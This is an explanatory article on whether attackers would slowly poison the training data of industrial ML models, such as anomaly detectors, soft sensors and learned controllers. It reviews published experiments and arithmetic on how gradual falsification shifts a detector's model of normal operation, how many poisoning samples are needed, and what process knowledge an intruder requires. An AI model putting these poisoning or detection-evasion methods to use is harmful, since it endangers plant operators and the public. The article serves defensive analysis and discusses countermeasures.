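# Slow poisoning of industrial training data: would attackers choose it?

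## How plants learn from their own records

Slow poisoning is an attack on an industrial plant through the data it uses to train its computer models. Water works, refineries, power stations and factories continuously record their operations. Some of them use these records to build models that monitor the process for trouble, estimate quantities that no instrument measures, recommend settings to operators or, in some places, control equipment. An intruder who falsified the records in small steps could make the resulting model wrong in a way that suits the intruder. Researchers have done this to detectors in experiments. It is much less clear whether a real attacker would prefer it to attacking the plant's controls directly, and that depends first on how the plant turns its records into a model.

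### From the tank to the training set

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and run a physical process, as opposed to the office IT that handles email and accounts. A single reading, such as the water level in a tank, passes through most of a plant's OT.

A sensor measures the level and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and controls valves, pumps and motors. The PLC compares the level with the value the operators want and starts or stops a pump accordingly. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) describes a typical layout in which the sensor, the pump and the PLC share one network segment. A separate control segment holds the machines that people work with: a workstation for supervising and programming the PLC, a screen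 showing the current state of the process, and the historian, a database that stores sensor readings and actuator states over time.

Training starts from a copy of these records. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) list the usual sources: historian exports, archived sensor traces, files from engineering workstations, alarm logs and operators' notes. A person or a script then lines up the timestamps, removes invalid rows and puts all the values on a common scale. In the resulting table, the tank level is one column among many. Ozbek and colleagues used data from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down treatment plant in Singapore whose recordings are a standard test set for researchers. After cleaning, their data had 44 columns and about 450,000 rows.

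The effect of a false tank level depends on where it becomes false. A false level at the sensor goes everywhere, including to the PLC, which may then run the pump at the wrong time. If the level is false only in the historian or the exported file, it affects only whatever uses that record, and the tank fills and empties as before. Ozbek and colleagues note that corrupting the record need not alter the running process.

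A safety instrumented system (SIS), which is separate from the rest of the chain, brings the process to a safe state when it crosses a set limit. On the tank, this might be an independent high-level switch that shuts the inlet. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other government agencies, nine in all from seven countries, classes some SIS as ordinary rule-based automation rather than machine learning. It also states that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in a plant. If an owner keeps machine learning out of the SIS, a poisoned model doesn't change the safety logic, and an attacker who wants the tank to overflow must also defeat the high-level switch.

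The remaining boundary lies between the plant network and the office network. It is often less solid than a diagram suggests, because people in the office want plant data. A historian connected to both networks can give an intruder a way across, as the US research organisation MITRE pointed out in *Data Historian Compromise*, an entry it has since retired from its catalogue of attackers' techniques. CISA and its partners therefore recommend that plants push data outwards, preferably through one-way links, so that an AI system on the office side has no standing connection into the plant.

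This protects the PLC better than it protects the data. Once the records are copied to the office network or a vendor's cloud service, anyone who can write to that copy can change the training data without entering the plant network. The agencies seem aware of this, since they tell owners to find out where their training data are stored, who can modify them, and what remote or offshore access AI vendors have.

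### The models and what depends on them

Most research has focused on anomaly detectors, which model normal plant behaviour and raise an alert when readings depart from it. Developers usually train them on normal operation alone because, as Ozbek and colleagues explain, normal data are easy to collect and recordings of attacks are scarce. These detectors therefore have no separate model of attacks, and false data in the training data directly distort their model of normal behaviour.

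Kravchik and colleagues studied a detector that uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of readings and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. If *y* stands for the actual readings at one moment and *ŷ* for the reconstruction, the residual *r* is the largest absolute difference between the two across all the sensors and actuators. The detector raises an alert when every residual in a short run of consecutive moments exceeds a threshold *τ*, so a brief spike doesn't set off an alarm. A deviation can also persist indefinitely without an alert if its residual stays under *τ*.

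A soft sensor uses easy measurements to estimate something that is slow, costly or impossible to measure. Kravchik and colleagues mention an example from earlier work, a model that predicts the mass flow in an industrial boiler. Predictive maintenance models similarly use past readings and repair records to estimate when a machine will fail. An optimiser proposes settings, such as the pump schedule that uses the least electricity. A learned controller, trained on recorded or simulated process data, issues the commands itself.

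Some of these models would be more useful to an attacker than others. A poisoned anomaly detector causes no damage itself but fails to flag a later attack, which the intruder still has to carry out by other means. A poisoned maintenance model might lead a plant to replace parts too early or too late. The harm from a poisoned soft sensor or optimiser depends on who or what acts on its output and how far the plant's fixed limits allow the process to move. Falsified records could move equipment without further action by anyone only through a learned controller or an optimiser whose settings take effect automatically.

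### Why the models need new data

A model that fits a plant well in spring may fit it badly by autumn, because pumps wear, sensors age, operators change the production plan and suppliers deliver different raw material. Practitioners call this drift. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study of two public datasets, recorded at different times on the same testbed, in which the plant had changed so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer. The boiler model needed regular retraining because the fuel feed was not standardised.

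Plants can update their models in two ways. In continuous, or online, retraining, the system refits the model on a schedule with newly collected data. The retraining window is the stretch of past data used in each fit. Kravchik and colleagues assume a sensible precaution, that only data that raised no alert enter the training set. The other approach is an occasional refit, in which engineers export a block of history, clean it, train a new model offline and put it into service. Ozbek and colleagues say that many operational pipelines work this way, and object that research on online retraining does not fully cover the risk.

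Continuous retraining gives an attacker frequent openings, but each one is narrow because the detector screens its own future training data, and if the training window moves forward, old falsified data eventually drops out. Occasional refits may be far apart, and people may look through the data first, but a single contaminated export then shapes the model until the next refit. Ozbek and colleagues describe two ways an export could become contaminated. Data from a period of attack can end up in the "normal" archive through missing labels or careless merging of files, or somebody can modify stored normal readings in place, which leaves the number of records unchanged. Accidents can produce either result as easily as intruders can.

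CISA and its partners list drift among the main risks of AI in plants and urge owners to update their models continuously with new OT data. In the same passage, they tell owners to include data poisoning in their threat models. Both pieces of advice are sound, but a plant that updates its AI models more diligently than it plans for poisoning gives an intruder more chances to influence those AI models.

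### What makes poisoning slow

Slow poisoning means falsifying training data in steps small enough to pass as normal, so that a later model is wrong in a way the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker wants a full tank to read low so that it overflows. A detector trained on clean data would flag the false reading at once, because it lies far from anything in the record. If the attacker instead shifts the reported level slightly, the residual stays under the threshold and the shifted readings enter the next training set. The new model reconstructs them more accurately, so the residual shrinks and the attacker can shift the level a little further.

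Kravchik and colleagues count poisoning as successful only if it meets three conditions. After retraining, the detector must accept the planned attack. It must also have accepted each poisoning sample, meaning each falsified stretch of data that entered the training set. And it must still accept genuine normal data, since a burst of false alarms would lead engineers to inspect the model. These conditions conflict because a large falsification moves the model faster but is more likely to set off an alert.

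Feeding false values to a model or controller that is already running differs from poisoning because it leaves the model unchanged, and its effect lasts only as long as the false values continue. Researchers call it evasion when the aim is to get past a detector. Kravchik and colleagues give a reason why an attacker might still choose poisoning. Earlier work suggested that an attacker who controls only some of the sensors may find it very hard to cause serious physical effects and evade a neural detector at the same time. Poisoning can get around this difficulty by altering the detector beforehand.

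Direct manipulation does not involve the model. The attacker changes commands, controller logic, set points or safety functions, which affects the process immediately. Poisoning can overlap with direct manipulation. In the attack Kravchik and colleagues tested, the intruder falsifies readings at the sensor, so the PLC receives the same false values as the detector. The poisoning may therefore disturb the process while it is still under way, which could expose the attacker. Changing the stored record avoids this disturbance but requires access to the historian or the exported data.

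Compared with direct manipulation, slow poisoning makes three demands:

- **Patience.** The steps have to be small, and nothing comes of them until the plant retrains the model and puts it to use.
- **Process knowledge.** The intruder has to know which readings look normal in this particular plant, which model uses them and what a wrong model would lead to. Kravchik and colleagues gave their simulated attacker full knowledge of the detector, including its retraining frequency, and defended the choice on the ground that state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial systems. Ozbek and colleagues assumed less, only a general understanding of the training pipeline and its data format.
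- **Lasting access.** The intruder has to keep the ability to falsify data for as long as the poisoning takes and, if the target is a detector, still be able to carry out the physical attack afterwards. Not knowing the retraining schedule makes this worse, because the falsification then has to be repeated.

### How widely plants rely on learned models

This matters only at plants that have such a model. Public evidence on how many do is thin and mostly qualitative. CISA and its partners write that operators of critical infrastructure have used machine learning and statistical models in engineering for many years. Security vendors, the oil company BP and several Australian infrastructure operators contributed to their guidance, which sorts the uses by the levels of the Purdue model, a common scheme for dividing a plant's devices and networks into layers.

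| Level | What is there | Uses of AI that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves | Source of training data |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
| 3 | Historians and site-wide systems | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
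| 4–5 | Office and business networks | Workflow optimisation; joint analysis of plant and office data |

The agencies present these as "established and potential" applications without saying which are which, so the list is a poor guide to what is common. Its wording gives some hints, though. Most entries end with an alert or a recommendation to a person, and for level 1 the agencies write only that "some modern" controllers run such models. Those models arrive already trained, so an attacker would have to poison the data wherever they were trained.

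There is less evidence about models that act without an operator. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to add points of human intervention where AI is updating control logic. They also expect vendors to sell more devices with AI functions for engineering and modifying control. This advice suggests that closed-loop use exists or is close, but it doesn't show how many plants have it. Their one detailed example, a fictional maintenance system for an industrial generator, only makes recommendations, and their monitoring advice gives such a system read-only access to plant data.

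The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still collecting this information in 2026. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced a NIST risk-management profile for AI in critical infrastructure and asked industry to report current and emerging uses. Their examples of what operators may deploy include plant monitoring, optimisation systems that alert human supervisors, and models that predict and maintain system stability. They expect infrastructure to rely increasingly on AI, but give no figures. Researchers are no more exact. Kravchik and colleagues write that plants "often" retrain detectors, and Ozbek and colleagues write that the use of machine learning for detection is growing.

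An attacker could probably find a detector or an advisory model to poison at many large sites, and a learned controller at far fewer. But even a model designed only to advise effectively controls the equipment if the operator accepts every recommendation. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may overlook safety-critical information when the system misses it, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

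### How officials rate the threat

The December 2025 guidance treats data poisoning as a possibility to plan for. It mentions poisoning twice, once in a list of things owners should protect their datasets from, where it includes "inadvertent" poisoning, and once as an example of an attack to add to threat models. It defines risk as a combination of probability and consequence, but it assigns no probability to poisoning and cites no real case. Its overview of risks singles out a different AI-specific attack, prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are planted in a language model's input.

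Their concern about plant records is largely about theft. They warn that gathering operational data in one place helps an attacker design a more targeted physical effect, and that network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information stay valuable to adversaries for a long time. An intruder in a historian might therefore gain more by reading the records than by changing them.

Later NIST documents do not change the assessment much. Sheh and Stanley stress a "heightened need for adversarial robustness" throughout the life of AI systems in critical infrastructure, again without citing a poisoning incident. ExecutiveGov, a news site covering the US government, reported that NIST was considering new guidance on AI, machine learning and anomaly detection for its main handbook on plant security. The September announcement of the draft revision, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*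 (2026), highlighted changes to asset management, network monitoring and security architecture, but not AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy of AI attacks published in November, includes data poisoning among its keywords, but NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as agentic systems, meaning AI that plans and acts with some independence, rather than industrial models.

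Officials write differently about attacks on controllers. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other federal agencies warned of a campaign against one manufacturer's PLCs in which the intruders used AI-generated scripts. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes their advisory: "This is not a theoretical risk — it is an active threat." The agencies described reconnaissance and tool development, not physical damage, but they could point to actual intruders looking for controllers, some of which were reachable from the open internet.

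## How slow poisoning works and how long it takes

A retraining detector screens its own future training data, so an intruder can poison it only in steps too small to raise an alert. The time this takes depends on how far each accepted step moves the model. Researchers have calculated this time exactly for a very simple detector, but have had to find it by experiment for neural networks.

### The arithmetic of patience

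The simplest detector stores the average of *n* past records and accepts any new record within a distance *r* of that average. Suppose each record is a tank's level, measured once a day, and the detector starts with a year of records, so *n* = 365. Their average is 2.00 metres and *r* is 0.10 metres. An intruder wants the detector to accept a false level of 2.40 metres. The average must first rise to 2.30 metres, a shift of 3*r*.

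On the first day, the highest false level that passes is 2.10 metres. It is one record among 366, so it raises the average by about a quarter of a millimetre, and the next day's false level can be that much higher. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, proved that the optimal strategy is to place every false record exactly at the edge of the accepted range, on the side of the planned attack. How quickly the shifts add up depends on what the plant does with its old records.

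If the plant keeps them all, each false record has less influence than the one before, because it joins a larger pile. The first shifts the average by *r*/(*n*+1), the second by *r*/(*n*+2), and so on. After *m* false records, the total shift is about

*r* ln((*n* + *m*)/*n*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Put the other way round, a shift of *s* takes *n*(e^(*s*/*r*) − 1) false records. For 3*r* that is about 6,970 days, or 19 years. The first *r* takes 1.7 years, the second 4.7 and the third 12.7.

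Nelson and Joseph (2006) first found this exponential growth, and Kloft and Laskov proved it again by a different method. They called the result "surprisingly optimistic" because it holds only for a detector that never discards old data, which is also slow to adapt to genuine change. A plant that retrains its detector to keep up with worn pumps and new raw material would lose much of the benefit.

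Suppose instead that the plant keeps the number of records fixed at *n* and that each new record replaces one equal to the current average. Each false record then lies *r* away from the one it replaces, so it shifts the average by *r*/*n*, however long the poisoning has gone on. After *m* false records the shift is *mr*/*n*, and a shift of 3*r* takes 1,095 days, or three years. The expected shift is the same if the plant discards a record at random. Kloft and Laskov concluded that a detector of this kind is not secure against an attacker who can insert unlimited records.

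Many real training windows drop the oldest record, an option that Kloft and Laskov describe in a longer report, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010). In the tank example, this shortens the poisoning to about 20 months. For the first year, each dropped record is a genuine one near 2.00 metres, which is below the rising average, so removing it raises the average further.

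They also tested a rule that looks harder to beat, in which each new record replaces the one most similar to it. In simulations with 100 records, the shift still grew steadily. With only a few measurements per record, it grew about as slowly as when the detector keeps everything, but with 100 measurements its rate came close to *mr*/*n*. Plant records often have dozens of measurements, so this rule would probably give a plant only part of the protection that keeping everything does.

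The three years in the example are three times the length of the training window. With a 30-day window, the attack would take 90 days, whether the plant takes a reading every day or every second. The attack would also take three years if the plant refitted its model once a year on the latest year of data, since the intruder gains at most one *r* per refit.

These figures are minimums for a shift of 3*r*, and they assume that the intruder knows exactly where the limit is. A cautious intruder who goes only halfway to the limit each time needs six years if the plant keeps a fixed number of records. If the plant keeps all its history, the same caution raises the time from 19 years to about 400.

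The results are different for small shifts, as the last column of the table shows. The largest shift that Kloft and Laskov needed for any of the real web attacks they studied was 0.18*r*.

| What happens to old records | Time for a shift of 3*r* | Time for a shift of 0.18*r* |
|---|---|---|
| The plant keeps them all | 19 years | 72 days |
| Each new record replaces an average one | 3 years | 66 days |
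| Each new record replaces the oldest one | 20 months | 60 days |

The rule for old records hardly matters when the planned attack already looks almost normal. The distance between the attack and normal operation matters more, and an intruder has some choice over it.

### When genuine data keep arriving

So far, every new record has been false. If genuine records keep arriving among the false ones, they pull the average back. Let *ν* be the share of new records that the attacker controls. For a detector in which new records replace average ones, Kloft and Laskov showed that the expected shift never exceeds

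*r* × *ν*/(1 − *ν*),

however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls half of the records can approach a shift of *r* but not pass it. With a fifth of the records, the ceiling is 0.25*r*, and with a twentieth it is about 0.05*r*. The shift of 3*r* in the tank example needs more than 75% of the records. Their formula also gives the time: with 90% of the records, the average shift reaches 3*r* after about four years instead of three, and with 80% after about seven.

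They checked the theory on 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's web server and on 20 kinds of real attack. The attacks lay close to normal traffic and needed shifts of 0.06*r* to 0.18*r*, so an attacker would have needed to control roughly 5 to 15% of the traffic. For one attack, the formula gave a critical share of 15.2%. In simulation, poisoning succeeded when the attacker controlled 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%.

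It isn't obvious how this share applies to a plant. Web requests come from many people, and an attacker sends only some of them. But an intruder who controls a level sensor can falsify every reading from it, so *ν* is 1 for that column of the data and 0 for all the others. The limit on the shift then disappears, but the intruder is still constrained by the relation between the false column and the genuine ones. If the reported level rises while the inflow and the pump stay the same, a detector that uses all three can flag the mismatch.

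Genuine data cause a second difficulty for the attacker. Once the average has moved by more than *r*, a tank at its usual level lies outside the accepted range and raises an alert. In the example, this happens when the average passes 2.10 metres, only a third of the way to the goal. From then on, the intruder must falsify the sensor continuously to prevent alerts during ordinary operation. In their longer report, Kloft and Laskov treat the false alarm rate as a separate limit on the attacker. The journal version, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012), concludes that such outside constraints can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult if the defender uses them properly. A rise in false alarms after a plant retrains its detector therefore deserves investigation before anyone widens the limits.

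### Early experiments: a network monitor and a resistant detector

Researchers tried gradual poisoning on computer networks before they tried it on industrial plants. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested several poisoning techniques against a detector of unusual network traffic and developed a defence. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many related measurements by a few main patterns of variation. In the gradual attack, which they called the Boiling Frog, the attacker added a little more false traffic in each retraining period, so the detector's model of normal traffic grew to include it.

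Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested slow poisoning on industrial data and found that it mostly failed. Their detector was an autoencoder, and they gave the simulated attacker full knowledge of it. They took ten sensor-falsifying attacks from the SWaT water treatment recordings and looked for false training data that would make the detector accept each one.

Many of these attacks lay far outside normal operation. In one, the reported tank level rose to 1.8 on a scale where the highest level in the training data was 1.0. Kravchik and Shabtai had already found in tests on artificial signals that poisoning could not reach such values, so they scaled the attacks down. Even then, only four of the ten got past the detector. One of those four needed no poisoning, because the scaled-down attack already fell below the alert threshold. The researchers stopped the other three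 by giving the detector data from two more related sensors, and stopped the fourth by halving the threshold.

They gave two possible reasons for the resistance. Physical measurements are tightly linked, so a model that has learned how a tank's level, inflow and pump state move together cannot easily be trained to accept a false level without getting something else wrong. The network was also small, with just enough parameters to describe the process, so changing them to fit the attack worsened its results on clean data.

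Such detectors process data in short overlapping sequences, which also makes poisoning harder, because each false reading appears in several sequences and must look plausible in every one. On artificial signals, hiding even a moderate attack could take more false samples than the training set had genuine ones, and the number needed grew almost in proportion to the size of that set.

### The SWaT experiments of 2021

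A year later, Kravchik and colleagues tested a similar detector on the same water plant data, and this time poisoning usually worked. They assumed the attacker controlled one sensor and, as before, had full knowledge of the detector. They chose seven attacks, all on tank levels, in which a false reading leads the PLC to overfill a tank or run it low.

The set-up probably explains part of the difference between the two results. The 2020 experiment used the extreme values in the attack recordings. The 2021 experiment simulated the attacks by making equivalent changes to normal data, because the recordings did not show what the true levels had been during an attack. No false reading differed from the true one by more than the width of the sensor's normal range. These attacks began closer to normal than those in 2020, and the arithmetic of the simple detector suggests that this can matter a lot.

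The table gives the number of poisoning samples that the simpler of the two methods needed. The columns on the right differ in how many consecutive readings the detector examined together. "Failed" means the method found no solution within 300 attempts.

| False level reading | Effect sought | Alert threshold | 2 readings | 10 readings | 20 readings | 30 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tank, raised slowly | Tank runs low | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
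| First tank, set high | Tank runs low | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| First tank, set very low | Overflow | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |
| Third-stage tank, set very high (first case) | Tank runs low | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Third-stage tank, set very high (second case) | Tank runs low | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Third-stage tank, lowered slowly | Overflow | 0.1 | 3 | failed | failed | failed |
| Fourth-stage tank, set low | Overflow | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |

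The method succeeded in 25 of the 28 settings, using 1 to 39 samples. A more elaborate method, which calculates how each false sample will change the trained network, succeeded in 20. The detector was generally harder to poison when it examined longer stretches of data.

The threshold also had a strong effect. At the looser setting of 0.2, the two attacks that change the level slowly barely stood out, so they needed only one or two samples, whatever the length of the sequences. The researchers repeated those tests at 0.1, and the table shows those results. They also found that the threshold could be lowered to 0.05 without causing any false alarms on the SWaT data, so most of the successful attacks faced a threshold four times as high as it needed to be.

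These numbers don't convert directly into weeks or months, because the length of a poisoning sample varies from plant to plant. Each sample has to be long enough to follow the natural rhythm of the process. In the tests on artificial signals, one sample was a tenth as long as the training set. One setting required 123 samples, or about 12 times the original training data. At that ratio, a plant with a month of training data would take about a year to collect that much data. The settings that required a single sample would take about three days, plus the wait for the next retraining.

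Kravchik and colleagues concluded that, with unlimited time, their methods could make the detector accept almost any attack on the artificial signals. They considered unlimited time unrealistic, since ordinary drift would undo the poisoning and a human operator would be more likely to notice a long campaign. They described the detectors as having "a certain inherent robustness", because the attacks often used more false data than there was genuine training data.

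Two other defences have little downside for the plant. Lengthening the sequences reduced the detector's score on the full set of SWaT attacks by only 2 to 4%. Running a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector side by side, with either able to raise an alert, made poisoning much harder. On artificial signals, a larger attack needed 8 poisoning samples against one detector and 5 against the other, but 62 against both.

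### Poisoning a detector the attacker does not know

All of these attackers knew the detector's design and settings. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) examined attacks made without some of that knowledge. Working only with artificial signals, they prepared poisoning samples against one detector and used them on another.

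In the mildest test, the second detector was the same network trained with a different algorithm (optimiser). The researchers report that the poisoning succeeded against the original detector in 32 cases, and that 13 of these (40%) carried over to one alternative algorithm and 9 (28%) to another. However, their detailed results list the same 13 and 9 transfers but only 16 original successes, which would make the rates 81% and 56%. On either count, the attack succeeded less often when the attacker didn't know the training algorithm, but it still sometimes worked.

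When the attacker didn't know the detector's sequence length, samples designed for short sequences usually worked on a detector with longer ones, but samples designed for long sequences usually failed on a detector with shorter ones. This test favoured the attacker because the researchers added all the samples to the training set at once. In a plant that screens new data, every sample would also have to pass the unknown detector before entering the training set.

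Poisoning samples made for an autoencoder failed against a different architecture, a convolutional network that detects short local patterns in the signal, in all 70 combinations of settings. They shrank the gap between the network's predictions and the attack by about as much as in the autoencoder, but not enough to bring it below the threshold. An intruder who doesn't know the architecture could perhaps make up for this with more samples, but the experiment did not test that.

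The 2022 work also tested poisoning on systems other than SWaT. Poisoning succeeded in most settings on data from a simulated water distribution network and a second water testbed, with between 1 and 135 samples. It also worked on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, but there the attacker had to predict how the controls would react to the false readings.

### When the intruder can change the archive

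The calculation of how long slow poisoning takes assumes that the intruder can only add new records. In their longer report, Kloft and Laskov point out that this kind of poisoning makes sense when an attacker has no permission to write to the existing training data. An intruder who can edit the historian or an exported file could change a year of stored levels in an afternoon, and the next model would learn from all of them. The changes would still have to pass any checks on the data, but the intruder would no longer have to wait for the model to move step by step.

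Ozbek and colleagues tested this situation in August 2026, again with SWaT data. They trained eleven detectors on normal records, contaminated the training data in three ways, and measured how well each detector found attacks in a separate, clean set. In two tests they inserted recorded attacks labelled as normal, chosen at random or by closeness to the average normal record. In the third, they added mild random noise to genuine normal records to represent altered historian values. The contamination ranged from 1 to 10% of the size of the clean training data.

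They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks found, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Random insertion at 1% sharply lowered several detectors' scores. Three detectors that compare a record with its nearest neighbours in the training data fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.40. The best detector on clean data, an autoencoder that processes sequences, fell from 0.88 to 0.44. The 1% was about 2,800 records, or about three-quarters of an hour of operation at one reading per second.

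By contrast, four of the eleven detectors, including one based on PCA, never lost more than 0.07 in any test. This is because a detector that compares each record with its closest neighbours can accept an attack as soon as the training data contains a similar one, whereas a detector that summarises all the data gives 1% of the records little weight. If the summary is a simple average, 1% of false records moves it only about 1% of the way towards them. The robust detectors were less accurate on clean data, scoring between 0.73 and 0.81, so a plant that chose its detector on clean results alone would tend to pick one that is vulnerable to poisoning.

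The insertion results probably overstate what an intruder could achieve. For most of the detectors, the researchers split the recordings at random, record by record. Of two readings taken a second apart, one could be inserted into the training data as "normal" while the other was used in the test as an attack to detect. The inserted data would therefore have nearly duplicated the test data. A real intruder would need records that closely resemble an attack that has not yet happened. The researchers also did not filter out inserted attacks before training. The best clean detectors caught roughly 80% of attack records, so engineers who ran the old detector over the data before training a new one would probably have removed most of the inserted attacks.

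The noise test has the opposite weakness. It had little effect on any detector, but it was too gentle to show that altered historian values are harmless. The noise was random, with as many upward as downward changes, so much of it cancelled out, whereas slow poisoning depends on changes that all push the same way. The noise was also small, at 0.15 of each sensor's normal variation. Even if every change had gone in the same direction, altering 10% of the records by that amount would have moved a sensor's average by only 0.015 of its normal variation.

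Ozbek and colleagues similarly say that their result does not establish robustness to corruption that is biased, coordinated between sensors, persistent over time or consistent with the physics of the process. An intruder who understood the plant would aim for those qualities. They also set the alert thresholds with clean, labelled data. If somebody had tampered with the historian, those data could be false too, and the thresholds might adapt to the falsification.

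### Learned controllers

All of the experiments described so far poisoned detectors. A poisoned controller, unlike a poisoned detector, could disturb the process by itself.

The danger is easiest to see in a controller that has learned a single number from plant records, namely how far a tank's level changes when a valve opens by a given amount. Call the true value *b* and the learned value *b̂*. When the level is wrong by an amount *e*, the controller divides *e* by *b̂* to decide how far to move the valve, and the remaining error is

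*e*(1 − *b*/*b̂*).

If the learned value is correct, the correction removes the error. If falsified records have halved the value, the correction is twice as large as it should be, so the level ends up just as far off on the other side and keeps swinging back and forth by the same amount. If the learned value is less than half the true one, each swing is larger than the last.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, Russo and Proutiere (2021) studied data poisoning against controllers that engineers design directly from recorded data. They looked for the changes to the data that would most harm the resulting controller and tested them in numerical simulations. Small, carefully chosen changes badly degraded the controller's performance and sometimes made the controlled system unstable.

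This is evidence that the method can work in principle, on simulated systems and with an attacker who can choose the changes freely. It does not show how long an intruder would need in a working plant. Some obstacles would be lower for a controller than for a detector. A controller fitted to exported history lacks the filter that slows poisoning during a detector's retraining, unless engineers add one.

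Other obstacles would be greater. In the tank example, the attacker has to halve the learned value. If the controller simply averages over its records, the attacker must either halve the recorded response in all of them or erase it from half of them. Engineers would have a good chance of noticing if they compared the new value with the old one or tried the controller on a simulation first. If the controller made the tank level swing, operators would also see it on their screens, whereas a poisoned detector shows no fault until it misses the attack it was meant to catch.

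## What the attacker must know about the process

In most of the detector experiments, the researchers gave their simulated attacker full knowledge of the target. A real intruder would have to find out how the plant works, what protects it and how it trains its models.

### The plant, its protections and its models

Suppose again that an intruder wants a tank to overflow. Knowledge of the plant includes which pump fills the tank, how quickly the level rises, and which tag (the name engineers give to a data point, such as "Valve 2") stands for the pump in the control software. Knowledge of the protections includes the alarms, the independent high-level switch and any mechanical devices that limit the flow. Knowledge of the model covers which readings it uses, when the plant retrains it and what checks the data must pass before retraining.

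Direct sabotage requires some knowledge of the plant and its protections, and how much depends on the intruder's aim. An intruder who only wants to stop production may need very little, because a clumsy change that trips the safety system is enough. Causing an overflow requires more knowledge, because the intruder must also defeat the high-level switch.

Poisoning a detector to hide the overflow requires all of that, plus knowledge of the model. To poison a learned controller, the attacker would have to predict how the poisoned model would move the equipment and whether the plant's protections would stop that movement.

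### What the plant's files reveal

In *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) examined what an attacker would have to learn about a small water system they had built from ordinary industrial equipment. They coined the term "process comprehension" for understanding all the physical and computational parts that keep such a system running safely.

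They aimed to make a tank overflow by moving water into it from another, without the operators noticing. A PLC ran the process, and operators could watch it on a local screen. A separate remote unit reported to a distant control centre, and a historian stored the data. The researchers went through the sources an intruder might use.

| Source | What it revealed | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| PLC program | Design of the process, its sensors and equipment, and the safety functions in the controller | Comments and names, in the worst case, if the copy came from the PLC itself rather than an engineer's computer |
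| Operator-screen files | What operators can see and control, tag names, and how the screen scales raw values | Easy readability, if the copy came from the screen itself |
| Historian files | Names matched to data addresses, and which data matter to decision makers | Some of the detail in the screen files |
| Network traffic | Live values and how often devices exchange them | What each value stands for |
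| Piping diagram | The physical layout, including mechanical parts that the PLC program may omit | The safeguards in the PLC program |

The piping diagram shows why no single source was enough. It included an extra level sensor on the first tank that reported directly to the remote unit. An intruder who had studied only the PLC, the screen and the historian could have deceived the local operators but still set off an alarm at the control centre. The diagram also showed check valves, which let water flow in only one direction and so prevent some attacks regardless of the commands an intruder sends.

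Intruders in office networks often delete log files to hide what they did. Green and colleagues point out that this can't hide a physical effect, because staff will notice a damaged machine or a malfunctioning plant. The intruder therefore has to conceal the effect from operators before the attack starts, which requires understanding every system that could reveal it. In one version of their attack, the researchers falsified the level inside the PLC, so the operators' screen and the historian both received the false value, but the remote unit still had its own sensor.

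Poisoning the anomaly detector removes only one of these sources of warning. If the intruder also falsifies the tank's level sensor, the operators' screen will show the false level, but an independent sensor can still detect the overflow, or a person walking past the tank can see it.

This study is better evidence of what an attacker needs to know than of how hard that knowledge is to get, because the researchers already knew the system, did not cover breaking into the network, and did not measure how long an outsider would need to learn it. Many of the files are on ordinary computers that an intruder can search with ordinary tools, so interpreting them may take more effort than stealing them. Green and colleagues also expected that an attacker would have to repeat much of this work at each new site, because even two water treatment works differ in scale, equipment and configuration.

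### What only the running plant reveals

One of the three researchers also attempted a more ambitious attack, using a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues (Krotofil, 2023, *Security of Cyber Physical Systems*). The attack was meant to reduce production over a long period without setting off alarms or making anyone suspect a cyberattack. The work took almost a year and a half, from first studying the process to the final results.

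Much of the difficulty came from behaviour that no diagram shows. A chemical plant doesn't respond in proportion to a change, and a disturbance in one vessel can reappear in a distant one. Two controllers may also work against each other. Krotofil concluded that an attacker can learn this behaviour only by making changes to the live process and watching what happens, which gives the plant's staff a chance to notice.

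The first plan was to ruin the catalyst, an expensive material that speeds up the reaction, by overheating the reactor. It failed because the hot gas leaving the reactor caused condensation in a heat exchanger further along, and the plant shut down before the catalyst had been hot long enough to be ruined.

Krotofil also had trouble measuring whether an attack was working. The plant had no instrument to analyse the stream leaving the reactor, and the temperature there showed whether production was rising or falling, but not by how much. Krotofil eventually worked out the missing figures from variables in the simulation's source code, which a real intruder wouldn't have. Some manipulations increased production. One successful manipulation cost the plant about $11,500 of product in 24 hours.

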